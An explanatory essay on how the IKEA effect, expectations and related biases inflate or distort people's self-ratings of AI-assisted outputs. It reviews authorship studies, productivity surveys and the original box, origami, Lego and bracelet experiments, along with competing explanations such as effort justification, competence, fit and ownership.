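# How the IKEA effect and related biases distort people's ratings of AI outputs they helped create

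## What a self-rating of an AI output measures

People who write, program or design with an AI system are often the first to judge the result, and sometimes the only ones. A researcher may ask them how good the finished text is, or a manager may ask how many hours the tool saved. Their answers are easy to collect, and claims about the value of AI rely a good deal on them. But these people took part in the work, and psychologists have documented several biases that can distort their answers. The best known is the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value something more because they made it themselves. Other biases come from what people expected of the tool and from a wish to please whoever is asking.

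*Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) measured the same pieces of writing in several ways. Its 176 participants, recruited online, each wrote three professional documents of at least 200 words. They wrote an email without AI help, and a project proposal in an editor where they could ask OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest the next sentence. They wrote a cover letter in the same editor, but with the assistant presented as "Emma", a style and tone coach. Each suggestion appeared in gray, and the writer could accept it or keep typing.

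After each task, the participants rated on a seven-point scale how much ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection they felt toward the text. Zhang and colleagues averaged the four ratings into a score for psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own regardless of who legally owns it. The participants also rated their satisfaction with the text and how demanding the task had been. Two trained raters and GPT-4o each scored every document from 1 to 7 for sentence structure, vocabulary, coherence and argument. The editor logged requests, acceptances and keystrokes, which the researchers used to estimate how much of each final draft had come from the model.

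The study therefore contains three kinds of evidence. In a self-rating, someone who helped make an output judges that output, the tool, or their own performance. An external rater judges an output without having helped make it. A language model that scores outputs in place of a human rater, as GPT-4o did here, is a model judge. An objective measure is a score that needs no opinion of quality, such as time taken, correct answers, tests passed or, in this study, the logged share of AI text. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in medical research between what patients report themselves, such as pain, what an observer has to judge, such as an X-ray, and what an observer only records, such as a death or the result of an automated test.

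The table gives the main results from Zhang and colleagues as changes from the unassisted email.

| Measure | Kind of evidence | Proposal with generic suggestions | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership (1–7) | Self-rating | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1–7) | Self-rating | about +0.5 | about +0.8 |
| Quality of the text (1–7) | Two external raters and a model judge | −0.28 | −0.18 |
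| Share of the draft from accepted AI text | Objective measure | +31 points | +28 points |

With AI help, people felt that the text was less theirs but were more satisfied with it, while the raters scored it the same or slightly lower. The drop of 0.18 for the cover letter is small enough to be chance. The satisfaction figures are less certain than the rest because they are differences between simple averages of the study's six subgroups, and Zhang and colleagues reported those averages without testing the difference. Satisfaction was, however, higher with AI in all six subgroups.

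### Four things people rate

The same people's ratings of ownership and satisfaction moved in opposite directions for the same texts. Whether self-ratings of AI work are too high or too low therefore depends on what people are rating. They commonly rate the output, their own share in it, the tool, or their own speed or performance.

A rating of the output is the easiest to check, because other people can judge the same text or program. The IKEA effect applies most directly to this kind of rating. Rating questions also often measure something other than quality. Participants in the authorship study rated their satisfaction with their writing, and they also reported about 0.9 points less workload on a seven-point scale when they had AI help. A writer may well be pleased with a decent proposal because it took little effort, but a reader who doesn't know how much effort it took has no reason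 to be pleased for the same reason.

When people rate their own share of an AI-assisted text, they report a feeling that only loosely matches how much they contributed. Zhang and colleagues gave half their participants suggestions tailored to a sample of their earlier writing. These participants accepted about five percentage points more AI text than the others, yet rated their ownership 0.43 points higher, apparently because suggestions in a familiar voice felt like their own. In an earlier experiment, reported in Joshi and Vogel's *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote alone rated their ownership 6.19 out of 7, while people who had to write prompts of at least 150, 175 or 200 words for an AI rated theirs about 4.5 to 4.7. Raising the minimum above 150 words made no difference to how much ownership people felt.

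How much ownership people feel over a text is also a poor predictor of whom they will credit as its author. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner, Lehmann and colleagues (2023) gave participants texts from a ghostwriter presented as either an AI or a human. Participants claimed more ownership when they believed the ghostwriter was an AI. Their sense of ownership correlated only weakly (0.24) with whether they named the AI as an author.

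A rating of the tool has a different weakness, because people can form an opinion of a tool before they use it. In the experiment behind *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), participants did a pointing task under three conditions. Two were placebos, in which participants were promised AI support but received none. They expected to do better in both placebo conditions, and most reported noticing some AI support, but their ratings after the task did not differ between the conditions. Even a rating based on experience can miss what a tool does for its users. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites research on designs that make people stop and think before they accept an AI's plan. The design that reduced over-reliance the most was not the one that participants found most helpful.

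Rating how AI affected one's own speed or performance is harder still, because it requires imagining the same job done without AI. People can even be wrong about whether it helped. *Metacognitive Scaffolds* also cites a study in which experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

What a self-rating measures also depends on the wording of the question. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, distinguishes gains in speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) from gains in value (how much more a person creates with it). The two differ when AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour and truthfully report a very large gain in speed, even though she would not have built one without AI.

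In practice, people do not rate these objects independently. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) analyzes sessions in which people worked with AI agents and then rated the outcome, the agent and the communication. The three ratings correlated at about 0.6, which suggests that people who liked the result tended to rate the agent higher too. The researchers measured quality with independent rubric scores because participants' own ratings would have partly reflected the same experience that quality was being compared with.

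*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of tests and questionnaires about using generative AI, concludes that self-report is still useful when the thing measured is subjective. A questionnaire about confidence measures confidence quite well, but it is misleading as a test of competence because respondents may be overconfident or underconfident. Similarly, the writer of a letter is best placed to say whether it feels like hers, but the logs are a better source on how many of its sentences she wrote.

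### Where people use these ratings

Almost every kind of AI evaluation uses self-ratings. User studies collect them routinely, usually next to an objective measure. In *SimXAI* (2026), 30 people without special training used two chatbots that explain the predictions of a diabetes model. They answered 92.1% of questions correctly with the new chatbot and 59.0% with the old one, and rated their clarity at 4.60 and 3.33 out of 5 respectively, so the two measures agreed. Workplace surveys more often have only the ratings. METR, for example, asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, about their gains from AI between February and April 2026. Public preference leaderboards rank models by votes between two answers, typically to a prompt the voter wrote. AI companies also rely on the judgement of their own staff. Anthropic used a survey of 16 employees as its main evidence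 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research, because most of the company's formal tests had become too easy for the model. For a later model, Mythos Preview, the company reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what such a figure could mean.

### Random error and bias

Any rating contains some error, and it matters most whether the errors point in the same direction. One participant in a good mood gives a 6 where he would normally give a 5, and another reads the scale more strictly and gives a 4. These errors are random, so their effect on the average shrinks as the number of people grows. If individual ratings typically scatter by 1.4 points, the average of 25 ratings will typically be off by 1.4/√25 = 0.28 points, and the average of 2,500 by 0.028 points.

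Now suppose that everyone adds half a point because they helped to make the output. The average is then half a point too high, whether there are 25 raters or 2,500. This is a bias. Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017) note in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies* that a biased study, repeated many times, would still reach the wrong answer on average. A large sample can make matters worse, because it gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number. A bias cancels out of a comparison between two conditions if it is equally large in both. If it is larger in one, which researchers call differential bias, the comparison is also wrong.

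METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes problems of both random error and bias in Anthropic's staff survey. METR thought 16 responses were too few and recommended a larger sample, which would reduce random error but not fix the other problems it raised. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input on whether the model fell under ASL-4, a tier of Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter safeguards. The label on the most important question described capabilities that the company did not expect to see within three months. Anthropic also followed up individually with only the five people whose first answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it thought that the wording and follow-up could both push answers toward lower capability. METR did agree that the risk from the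 model was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a risky field of research.

### Random assignment, blind rating and effect size

Random assignment, a standard defense against bias, makes groups alike on average before the experiment starts. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned which participants got personalized suggestions, so they can credit the extra 0.43 points of ownership to the personalization. But they did not randomize which documents came with AI help. Everyone wrote the email alone and the cover letter with Emma, so the drop in ownership mixes the effect of AI with any difference between writing an email and writing a cover letter. The same problem affects the rise in satisfaction.

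Blind rating means rating without knowing who or what made the output, or under which condition. An editor who scores unlabeled cover letters cannot be swayed by a label showing which ones were written with AI. Writers cannot rate their own letters blind, because they remember accepting the AI's sentences. Higgins, Savović and colleagues treat any outcome that participants report while knowing their own treatment as raising at least "some concerns" about bias, and almost every self-rating of work done with AI fits that description.

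An effect size expresses how large a difference is relative to how much people vary. The usual measure, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread within the groups. If one group averages 5, another averages 4, and the typical spread is 2 points, *d* is 0.5. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) explains that because the units cancel, researchers can compare results from a seven-point scale with results from a nine-point one, or a questionnaire with a physiological measurement. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although *Meaningful Associations Redux* stresses that an effect's importance depends on the context.

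The authorship study shows why the conversion helps. Ownership ratings for the email and the proposal had a within-group standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so their fall of 1.03 points is a *d* of roughly 0.7. Quality scores had a standard deviation of about 1 point and fell by 0.28, a *d* of roughly 0.3. Satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points and rose by 0.5, also a *d* of roughly 0.3. Measured in standard deviations, then, the writers' satisfaction with the proposals rose by about as much as the raters' scores fell.

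## The experiments that established the IKEA effect

Several things besides the IKEA effect could explain why Zhang and colleagues' writers were happier with their AI-assisted texts than the raters were. The experiments that gave the IKEA effect its name were much simpler and did not involve AI. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) gave people storage boxes, origami paper and Lego sets, and compared how much they valued things they had made with how much they, or other people, valued similar things they had not made themselves.

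### Boxes and the bidding procedure

In the first experiment, Norton and colleagues paid 52 people at a university in the southeastern United States $5 each to take part. They randomly assigned some to assemble a plain black IKEA storage box and gave the others an identical finished box to inspect. Everyone then bid on the box in front of them. Builders bid $0.78 on average, 63% more than the $0.48 that non-builders bid. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 out of 7 against 2.50, though even their rating was below the midpoint of the scale. The gaps are about 0.6 standard deviations for the bids and 1.0 for liking.

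People pay more for products they have customized, partly because the result suits their taste, and they may also value things they can show off. To limit both effects, the researchers chose a dull black storage box, which gave its builder no design choices and little to boast about.

People have little reason to answer accurately when they are only asked what they would pay. Norton and colleagues therefore used a version of a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964 for measuring willingness to pay, the highest price a person would give for an item. The participant states a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at the drawn price, not at the bid. Otherwise, there is no sale.

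A participant does best to bid honestly because her bid decides whether she buys the box but doesn't affect the price. Suppose the box is worth 80 cents to her. Bidding $1 instead of 80 cents changes the outcome only when the price falls between those two amounts. At 90 cents, for example, she has to buy the box and loses 10 cents. Bidding 60 cents instead of 80 changes the outcome only when the price falls between 60 and 80 cents. At 70 cents, she misses a purchase that would have left her 10 cents better off.

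The arithmetic also shows that the best bid is the item's value to the bidder. If every price from 0 to 100 cents is equally likely, a bid of *b* cents on an item worth *v* cents brings an average gain of (*vb* − *b*²/2)/100 cents. With *v* = 80, that is 32 cents for a bid of 80, and 30 cents for a bid of either 60 or 100. Bidding *v* is also best under other price distributions, so the participants did not need to know how the experimenters would draw the price.

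This makes a bid harder to inflate than a rating. People can overrate their own work on a seven-point scale without losing anything, but an inflated bid can cost them money. A bid still measures how much someone wants the object, though, and a person could want it very much without thinking it especially good.

### Origami and what makers expect of others

The second experiment is closer to a comparison of self-ratings with outside ratings. It involved 106 volunteers in a student center in the northeastern United States. Some folded a paper frog or crane from an instruction sheet, taking as long as they liked, and bid between 0 and 100 cents for what they had made. While these makers worked on an unrelated study, Norton and colleagues showed their pieces to other people, who bid without knowing who had made them or what the makers had bid. Another group bid on frogs and cranes folded by two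 research assistants who were very experienced in origami.

In Norton and colleagues' origami experiment, makers bid an average of $0.23 for their own pieces. Other people bid $0.05 for the same pieces and $0.27 for pieces made by experts. Makers thus bid nearly five times as much as outsiders for the same work, and the 4-cent gap between their bids and the bids for expert pieces was well within chance. The makers never saw the expert pieces, so the experiment doesn't show that amateurs think their work is as good as an expert's, as people sometimes assume.

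The makers may have bid high because they wanted to keep their frogs, even though they knew nobody else would want them. To check, the researchers asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid on it, and estimate what the average student at their university would bid for it. The students bid $0.19 and expected others to bid $0.21. Norton and colleagues took this as some evidence that makers believed their work was valuable.

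With 14 people, the test can't show that makers expected others to bid the same amount as they did. The reported statistics are compatible with makers expecting others to bid anywhere from about 8 cents less than themselves to about 12 cents more. The students also gave both numbers for the same crane, so their own bid may have been the starting point for their guess. The test is still evidence against the idea that makers knew how little outsiders would pay. Even a guess 8 cents below the students' own bid would be 11 cents, and strangers in the main experiment had bid 5. This matters for self-ratings because people who expect everyone to agree with them can't allow for their attachment to their work when someone asks how good it is.

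### Work that people took apart or left unfinished

Norton and colleagues suspected that effort makes people value a thing more only if the effort succeeds. They tested this with 118 students and Lego sets of 10 to 12 pieces that made a helicopter, a bird, a dog or a duck. Some students received a finished set, some built one, and some built one and then took it apart. The students worked in pairs, and each bid on both their own set and their partner's.

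Builders bid $0.84 for their own set and $0.42 for their partner's. Students with a ready-made set bid $0.32 and $0.26, and students who had taken their set apart bid $0.43 and $0.29. Only the builders' gap was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. The size of the gap also differed between the three groups, but that difference was only just significant. The students who took their sets apart had handled the pieces for longer than the builders, and they could have rebuilt the set quickly if they had won it.

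The amounts are harder to interpret than those in the other experiments because here the highest bidder paid her own bid. A student who bid everything a set was worth to her would gain nothing by winning it, so she had reason to bid less, and how much less depended on what she expected her partner to bid. The comparison between a student's two bids is more informative than either amount.

The last experiment used storage boxes again, with 39 participants. Norton and colleagues had some people finish assembling a box and asked the others to stop before the last two steps. People with finished boxes bid $1.46, and people with unfinished ones bid $0.59. The participants also rated how much of a "do-it-yourself" person they were. Keen do-it-yourselfers tended to bid more overall, but finishing the box seemed to raise bids about equally for them and for everyone else. A sample of 39 would probably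 miss all but a large difference in that effect between the two groups.

This experiment had no group with ready-made boxes, so it can't show whether working on a box without finishing it adds nothing to its value or merely adds less. The $0.48 bid for ready-made boxes in the first experiment isn't a usable baseline, because bids evidently vary a lot between groups of students. Builders in that experiment bid only $0.78 for a finished box, and builders here bid nearly twice as much. An unfinished box is also a slightly worse purchase, since the buyer still has to finish it.

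### The loom-band replication

Most of these experiments were small, all took place at American universities, and the products were cheap. In *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017) tested the same idea with 103 students at a German university. They told the students that a jewelry start-up wanted to launch loom-band bracelets, which people weave from small rubber bands. Barth's dissertation (2019) includes the paper and its full tables.

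The researchers randomly assigned the students to five groups of 19 to 26. One group chose a bracelet from three ready-made ones and wrote an essay about their thoughts and feelings while inspecting it. Another made a bracelet from a kit, which took a beginner about 20 minutes. The other three groups also worked with the kit but heard that the company might put the best designs into production. One of these groups finished the bracelet and kept it intact, another had to stop halfway when a research assistant interrupted them, and the third had to take the finished bracelet apart. Everyone then bid under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

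Students bid 0.29 on average for a ready-made bracelet and 1.65 for one they had made (the tables give no currency, but the students were paid in euros). The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, far larger than for the storage boxes. The prospect of having the design produced raised the average to 2.06, an increase that could be due to chance. Taking the bracelet apart lowered the average to 0.66, which agrees with the Lego result.

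The evidence on unfinished work was weaker. Students whom the assistant had interrupted bid 1.53, and the drop from 2.06 was not significant. With about 20 people in each group and widely varying bids, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. But students bid significantly more for a half-made bracelet than for a ready-made one, by 1.23. This comparison, which the experiment with unfinished boxes lacked, is evidence against the view that work must be complete to raise value. A summary table in the paper nevertheless lists both interrupting and destroying the work as conditions under which the effect disappears, though the results support this only for destruction.

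### The average across 45 studies

Pelled's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *When labor leads to persuasion*, pooled 45 studies of how highly people valued a product they had put work into. Most measured value in money, and some used ratings. Pelled gave more precise studies more weight and found an average effect of *d* = 0.57, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.69. Across 17 studies, the effect on how much people liked the product was also 0.57.

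That average is probably too high, because researchers are less likely to publish small studies with weak results. Pelled checked for this by plotting each study's effect against its precision. The results of small studies vary more than those of large ones, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel around the average. When studies are missing from one side, a method called trim-and-fill removes the small studies that make the funnel lopsided, estimates its center, and then restores them along with mirror images that stand in for the missing results. Pelled's calculation involved 13 studies and lowered the average to 0.38, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.51. Two other tests also showed that the funnel was lopsided. The correction is still a guess about studies nobody has seen, and small studies can have larger effects for other reasons, such as a stronger treatment.

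An effect of 0.38 is modest but could easily matter. It would be worth about half a point on a seven-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as ownership ratings did in Zhang and colleagues' study. If values follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen maker would value the product more than a randomly chosen non-maker about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

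The results also varied widely. Pelled estimated that about 79% of the variation between the studies came from real differences between them, not chance, so 0.38 is a poor prediction for any particular product. Some studies found no IKEA effect. In an experiment by Fink and Geldman that Pelled describes, people who had built a piece of software would pay no more for it than people who hadn't, and would pay less if they had to design it themselves. Davidov and Nazzal (2026), in *IKEA Effect in the Evaluation of Academic Assignments*, summarize a study of investment portfolios by Brunner, Gamm and Mill. Investors who had assembled their own portfolio felt more attached to it, but valued it no more and traded no differently.

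Pelled looked for product features that might explain the variation. Neither customizing the product nor physically handling it while making it mattered on its own, but the two did matter in combination.

| How people made the product | Examples | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, without customizing it | Storage boxes, Lego sets | 0.75 |
| Digitally, and customized it | T-shirt designs, music playlists | 0.63 |
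| By hand, and customized it | Tote bags, drawings | 0.44 |
| Digitally, without customizing it | 3D-printed key chains, an investment portfolio | 0.29 |

The two digital rows are the most relevant to AI outputs. The effect was more than twice as large for customized digital products as for uncustomized ones. The estimate for uncustomized products, 0.29, is not reliably above zero, since its interval runs from −0.02 to 0.59. Judging by Pelled's list of studies, it rests on seven experiments with 3D-printed objects and the one on portfolios. Pelled notes that participants in the 3D-printing studies did little more than press a button. Someone who types a single short request to an AI and accepts the result does about as much. Someone who specifies, selects and edits is more like the person designing a T-shirt, and might overvalue the result more.

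Nobody on Pelled's list was using generative AI, and there are two other reasons to be careful with that inference. The difference between 0.63 and 0.29 fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.058), and part of the higher value people put on customized products is justified. A person who designs her own T-shirt gets one that suits her, so she has a good reason to pay more for it than for someone else's. Norton and colleagues avoided this problem by using products that nobody could customize.

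### Assembled texts

Pelled also ran three experiments with text. Participants either read a short paragraph recommending a health practice, such as wearing sunscreen daily, or reassembled the same paragraph from scrambled pieces. They then rated the text on qualities such as how logical and believable it was, and estimated the dollar value of the editing work. The third experiment used an easy and a hard version of the reordering task.

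| Experiment | Pay for editing: assembled | Pay for editing: read | Rating of text (1–7): assembled | Rating of text (1–7): read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 students | $9.49 | $7.06 | 4.89 | 5.14 |
| 95 students | $12.07 | $8.60 | 5.57 | 5.65 |
| 534 US adults | $13.21 (easy), $12.20 (hard) | $11.16 | 5.95 (easy), 6.04 (hard) | 5.79 |

People who had assembled the text put a higher price on the editing than readers did in all three experiments, although in the third the difference was significant only for the easy puzzle. Their ratings of the text itself were less consistent. They rated it significantly lower than readers did in the first experiment, and there was no reliable difference in the second. In the third they rated it higher, but the difference was significant only for people with the hard puzzle, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

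The task itself may have caused the low rating in the first experiment. Some sentences made sense in more than one order, but the program accepted only one, and participants never saw the finished paragraph. Pelled fixed both problems in the second experiment, and the disadvantage almost disappeared.

The pay question is weak evidence of bias. People who had assembled the paragraph put a price on their own work, while readers put a price on editing they had not watched. The readers did not know how scrambled the paragraph had been, so the assemblers may simply have been better informed. People can also rate their own contribution highly without thinking that the text is any good. The rating of the text is closer to what a researcher asks when someone evaluates an AI-assisted draft, and it gave weaker results than the pay question.

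The third experiment also tested customization. Half the participants chose a color scheme for the web page that showed the text. They rated the text lower than the other participants, at 5.80 against 6.05, and put a lower price on the editing. Among those who chose a color, assembling the text made no difference to the price. This is the opposite of what the meta-analysis would lead us to expect for a digital product, though picking one of three colors is a very limited form of customization.

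Pelled mainly wanted to know whether assembling a persuasive text would make people agree with it more, and there is little sign that it did. In the third experiment, average agreement was 5.50 among readers, 5.48 after the easy puzzle and 5.41 after the hard one. Assembling the text raised people's opinion of it, and people with a higher opinion of it tended to agree with it more. After accounting for this, the direct link between effort and agreement was negative, and the total effect was not significant. In the discussion, Pelled describes the direct link as running in the expected direction, which does not match the reported coefficient.

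### Student work

Davidov and Nazzal studied grades for final-year projects in industrial engineering at Azrieli College of Engineering in Jerusalem. For 20 project presentations, students graded their own work right after presenting, and about 30 classmates graded each presentation. The students' own grades were significantly higher than their classmates' average. For 25 presentations the following year, the students' own grades were also significantly higher than those of the staff judges, who did not include the project's adviser.

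The third comparison used the college's grading records. At the final conference, each project's adviser and two or three other staff members grade it independently. Across 115 projects, the adviser's grade was on average 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the other judges' average, and 1.6 points higher than the highest grade from any other judge. The gap did not vary significantly with project type, team size or adviser.

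These gaps look real, but Davidov and Nazzal's conclusion that they confirm the IKEA effect in academic grading is too strong, because nobody randomly assigned people to make, supervise or only judge a project. Advisers had supervised the work for two semesters while the other judges were assessing a presentation, so the advisers may have known about strengths that a short talk didn't reveal. They may also have wanted their students to do well. In the comparison with staff, the students stated the grade they expected, and a student can overestimate how generous the judges will be without overrating the project.

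## Why people value what they have made

The experiments with boxes, cranes and bracelets show that making something usually raises its value to the maker, but not why. People may be trying to justify their effort, or they may enjoy the proof that they can do something well. The object may simply suit their taste, or they may feel that it belongs to them. They may also take effort as a sign of quality. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they make different predictions, so researchers have been able to design experiments whose results favor some over others.

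### Justifying the effort

Effort justification means valuing a result more to make sense of the effort put into it. The idea comes from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), in which people feel uncomfortable when two of their beliefs clash and change one of them to feel better. Suppose someone goes through an unpleasant initiation to join a club that turns out to be dull. She can tell herself that the initiation wasn't so bad, or that the club is better than it seems. The worse the initiation was, the harder it is to play down, so a harsh one should make her like the club more.

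Members of clubs with harsh initiations might also like their clubs more because only keen people put up with the initiation. Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, avoided this problem by assigning people to initiations at random. They recruited 63 college women for what they described as a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, some had to read 12 obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter. Others read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened over headphones to the same deliberately dull recording, in which three students talked haltingly about the sexual behavior of animals.

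The women rated the discussion and the people in it on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Those who had the severe initiation averaged 11.5 per scale, compared with 10.1 after the mild initiation and 9.8 after none. The gap between the severe initiation and none is about one standard deviation, while the mild initiation made no reliable difference. Kamau (2013), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do*, repeated the experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. A reward gives people another reason for having put up with the initiation, so it should change how much they need to justify. The effect of a severe initiation did depend on whether people received the reward.

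The women in Aronson and Mills's experiment had not made the discussion they rated. If effort justification also explains the IKEA effect, people should value anything they worked for, even if someone else made it, and value it more the harder they worked. Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018), in *When and how does labour lead to love*, tested both predictions with 128 children aged five and six. Some children stuck ten pieces onto a foam monster, and others stuck five onto a half-finished one. Some then kept the monster they had built, while others handed it over and got a different one as a reward. Before and after the task, the children divided ten coins between a monster and another toy to show how much they valued the monster.

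The results did not clearly support either prediction. Children who attached ten pieces raised their valuation of the monsters by 0.30 coins on average, while children who attached five raised it by 0.76. Effort justification predicts the opposite, though the difference could be due to chance. Valuations rose more among children who kept what they had built (0.82) than among those who received a reward (0.23), but this difference fell just short of significance.

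The test required fairly little effort, however. Aronson and Mills thought their mild initiation had no effect because it was too easy to need justifying, and sticking eyes on a foam monster is fun and takes a minute or two. Marsh and colleagues acknowledged that the children may not have seen extra building as extra effort. Their result is good evidence that the IKEA effect can occur without much effort to justify, but it is little guide to how someone values a report after a miserable week of work on it.

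### Feeling competent

A finished object can also show its maker and other people that she is good at something. Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012) proposed in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect* that this is why people value what they build. It would explain why people in the earlier experiments did not bid much more for Lego sets they had taken apart. If they are right, people who already feel good about themselves should also gain less from building things.

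In Mochon and colleagues' first experiment, 75 participants either built a Lego car or inspected a finished one, and then bid on it. Builders bid $1.20 on average and the others bid $0.57. Participants then rated how proud they were of the car and whether they planned to show it off. The two ratings averaged 4.39 out of 7 for builders and 2.81 for the others. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect remains after accounting for a possible explanation. Accounting for pride reduced the effect of building on bids from about 62 cents to 29 cents, which was no longer significant. Builders were also in a better mood, but mood did not explain their bids.

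This is only suggestive, because participants rated their pride after bidding. Someone who has just bid a lot for a Lego car may say she is proud of it because she values it, not the other way around. The second experiment is more convincing because the researchers changed how people felt before they saw the product. They asked 119 students to rank 11 personal values. Half then wrote about their most important value, a common way of making people feel more secure, and half wrote about the value they had ranked ninth. Among students who wrote about their ninth-ranked value, those who built a storage box bid significantly more than those who received a finished one. Among students who wrote about their most important value, builders bid slightly but not significantly less than non-builders. Writing about their most important value seems to have removed the IKEA effect, although the evidence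 that the effect differed between the two groups was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

Mochon and colleagues also tried making people feel less competent. They gave 75 people either easy or very hard math problems, then asked whether they would rather assemble a bookcase themselves or get it ready-made. After the hard problems 58% chose to assemble it, compared with 33% after the easy ones. In a follow-up with 41 people, 74% chose a table that needed assembly after hard problems and 27% after easy ones. These small studies of imaginary purchases show that people who feel incompetent are more likely to choose something they can build, but they don't show that people overvalue it afterward. Most people don't seek out this kind of work. Of another 51 people, 92% said they would pay more for products that came ready-assembled.

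### Fit with one's own taste

Part of what people pay for in a customized product is a better fit. In *The "I Designed It Myself" Effect in Mass Customization*, Franke, Schreier and Kaiser (2010) tested whether designing something adds value beyond this. They showed 109 students the same college T-shirt design. One group only bid on the shirt, and offered €4.75 on average. Another group spent about 23 minutes recreating the design in an online tool, then bid on the shirt "they had designed," and offered €6.85. The rest also recreated the design but bid on the original shown on a poster, and offered €5.26.

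The same company would have printed the same design in every case, so students who bid on their own version had no reason to expect a nicer shirt. Students who recreated the design and bid on the poster had spent as long looking at it and received as much attention from the researchers, yet they bid about as much as students who had designed nothing. Students placed the extra value only on the version they thought of as their own.

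Fit still matters when people can choose the design. In another experiment, 116 students either designed the graphics for a pair of skis or picked a favorite from 28 professional designs. The first group bid €74 for their designs, and the second group bid €46 for theirs. The first group also said the result suited them better and felt a much stronger sense of accomplishment. Both ratings predicted how much people bid, but ratings of how exhausting and time-consuming the process was did not. This is further evidence against effort justification, at least for tasks that people don't find very unpleasant.

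Fit and authorship also appear to strengthen each other. Franke and colleagues asked other students to reproduce either an attractive T-shirt design or a mediocre one. Reproducing the design raised the average bid from €5.35 to €10.25 for the attractive shirt and from €5.24 to €7.18 for the mediocre one. In a study of wristwatches, students who could only choose among set colors, faces and numerals bid €19 for their design, while students who could also draw or upload pictures bid €30. Better fit explained some of this difference, but a significant difference remained after the researchers accounted for fit and for how demanding the task was.

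Franke and colleagues concluded that making design tools easier to use has a drawback. A tool that asks for a customer's preferences and does most of the designing could give her exactly what she wants without making her feel that she designed it.

### Ownership and the disagreement over it

People usually ask for more money to give something up than others will pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. The same tendency could explain the IKEA effect if making something causes people to feel that it is theirs. Psychologists who study ownership have argued that people come to feel an object is theirs by controlling it, getting to know it well, or putting something of themselves into it, and making an object involves all three.

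Pelled found support for this in 13 studies that measured both felt ownership and value. Studies in which making a product raised felt ownership more also tended to report a larger rise in value. Based on the estimated slope, an effect on ownership half a standard deviation larger would go with an effect on value about 0.38 standard deviations larger. Pelled found no such pattern for people's feelings about their own abilities, but only four studies had measured those, so this is only weak evidence against the competence explanation.

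Marsh and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the effect does not depend on ownership. They asked another 64 children to build foam monsters, but told them beforehand that the monsters would go on a museum wall and that nobody could take one home. The children still raised their valuation of the monster they had built by 0.92 coins, about as much as builders who kept theirs, while their valuation of an identical monster hardly changed. Shown the two side by side, 83% said they liked their own better. Marsh and colleagues suggested that people come to see the things they make as part of themselves. In an earlier experiment, they had found the effect in five- and six-year-olds but not reliably in three- and four-year-olds, and children's sense of self develops a good deal around that age.

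Both findings can be right, because they concern different things. Pelled pooled measures of how strongly adults felt that a product was theirs. Marsh and colleagues took away the children's right to keep the monster, but did not measure whether the children still felt it was theirs. A child may well think of a monster on the museum wall as hers. Marsh and colleagues accepted that this was possible, though they argued that losing access to the monster and control over it should have weakened the feeling. Ownership could also strengthen the IKEA effect without being necessary for it. Pelled excluded studies of children, so the findings may also differ partly because of age.

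Walasek, Rakow and Matthews, in *When does construction enhance product value*, come closest to settling the question because they varied making and legal ownership separately in adults. Each of 168 volunteers assembled a small science kit, watched a video of it being assembled, assembled a different kit, or did an unrelated task. The experimenter then told each person either that the finished science kit was theirs or that they could acquire it. Among owners, people who had assembled the kit gave it a median value at least 56% higher than any other group did. Assembling it made no significant difference among non-owners.

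The same pattern appeared with a wooden butterfly kit, though it was weaker and not significant with Lego animals. So legal ownership can matter a lot to adults, even if it didn't matter to the children at the museum. But it isn't always necessary, since builders in other experiments bid extra for storage boxes and T-shirts they did not own. Walasek and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. Their instructions stressed that the buyers did not own the product, and the buyers may have had most of the fun of a construction kit while building it. The buyers may also have been disappointed to learn only after the work that the result wasn't theirs.

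Walasek and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the view that felt ownership raises value. In the butterfly experiment, people who had assembled the kit felt more ownership whether or not they legally owned it, but only the legal owners valued it more. A mediation analysis did not show that felt ownership accounted for the higher prices. Pelled's result is a correlation between studies, so a more absorbing task could raise both felt ownership and value without one causing the other. I don't think these results single out one explanation. Legal ownership can strengthen the effect, and felt ownership usually accompanies it, but nobody has shown that felt ownership causes it.

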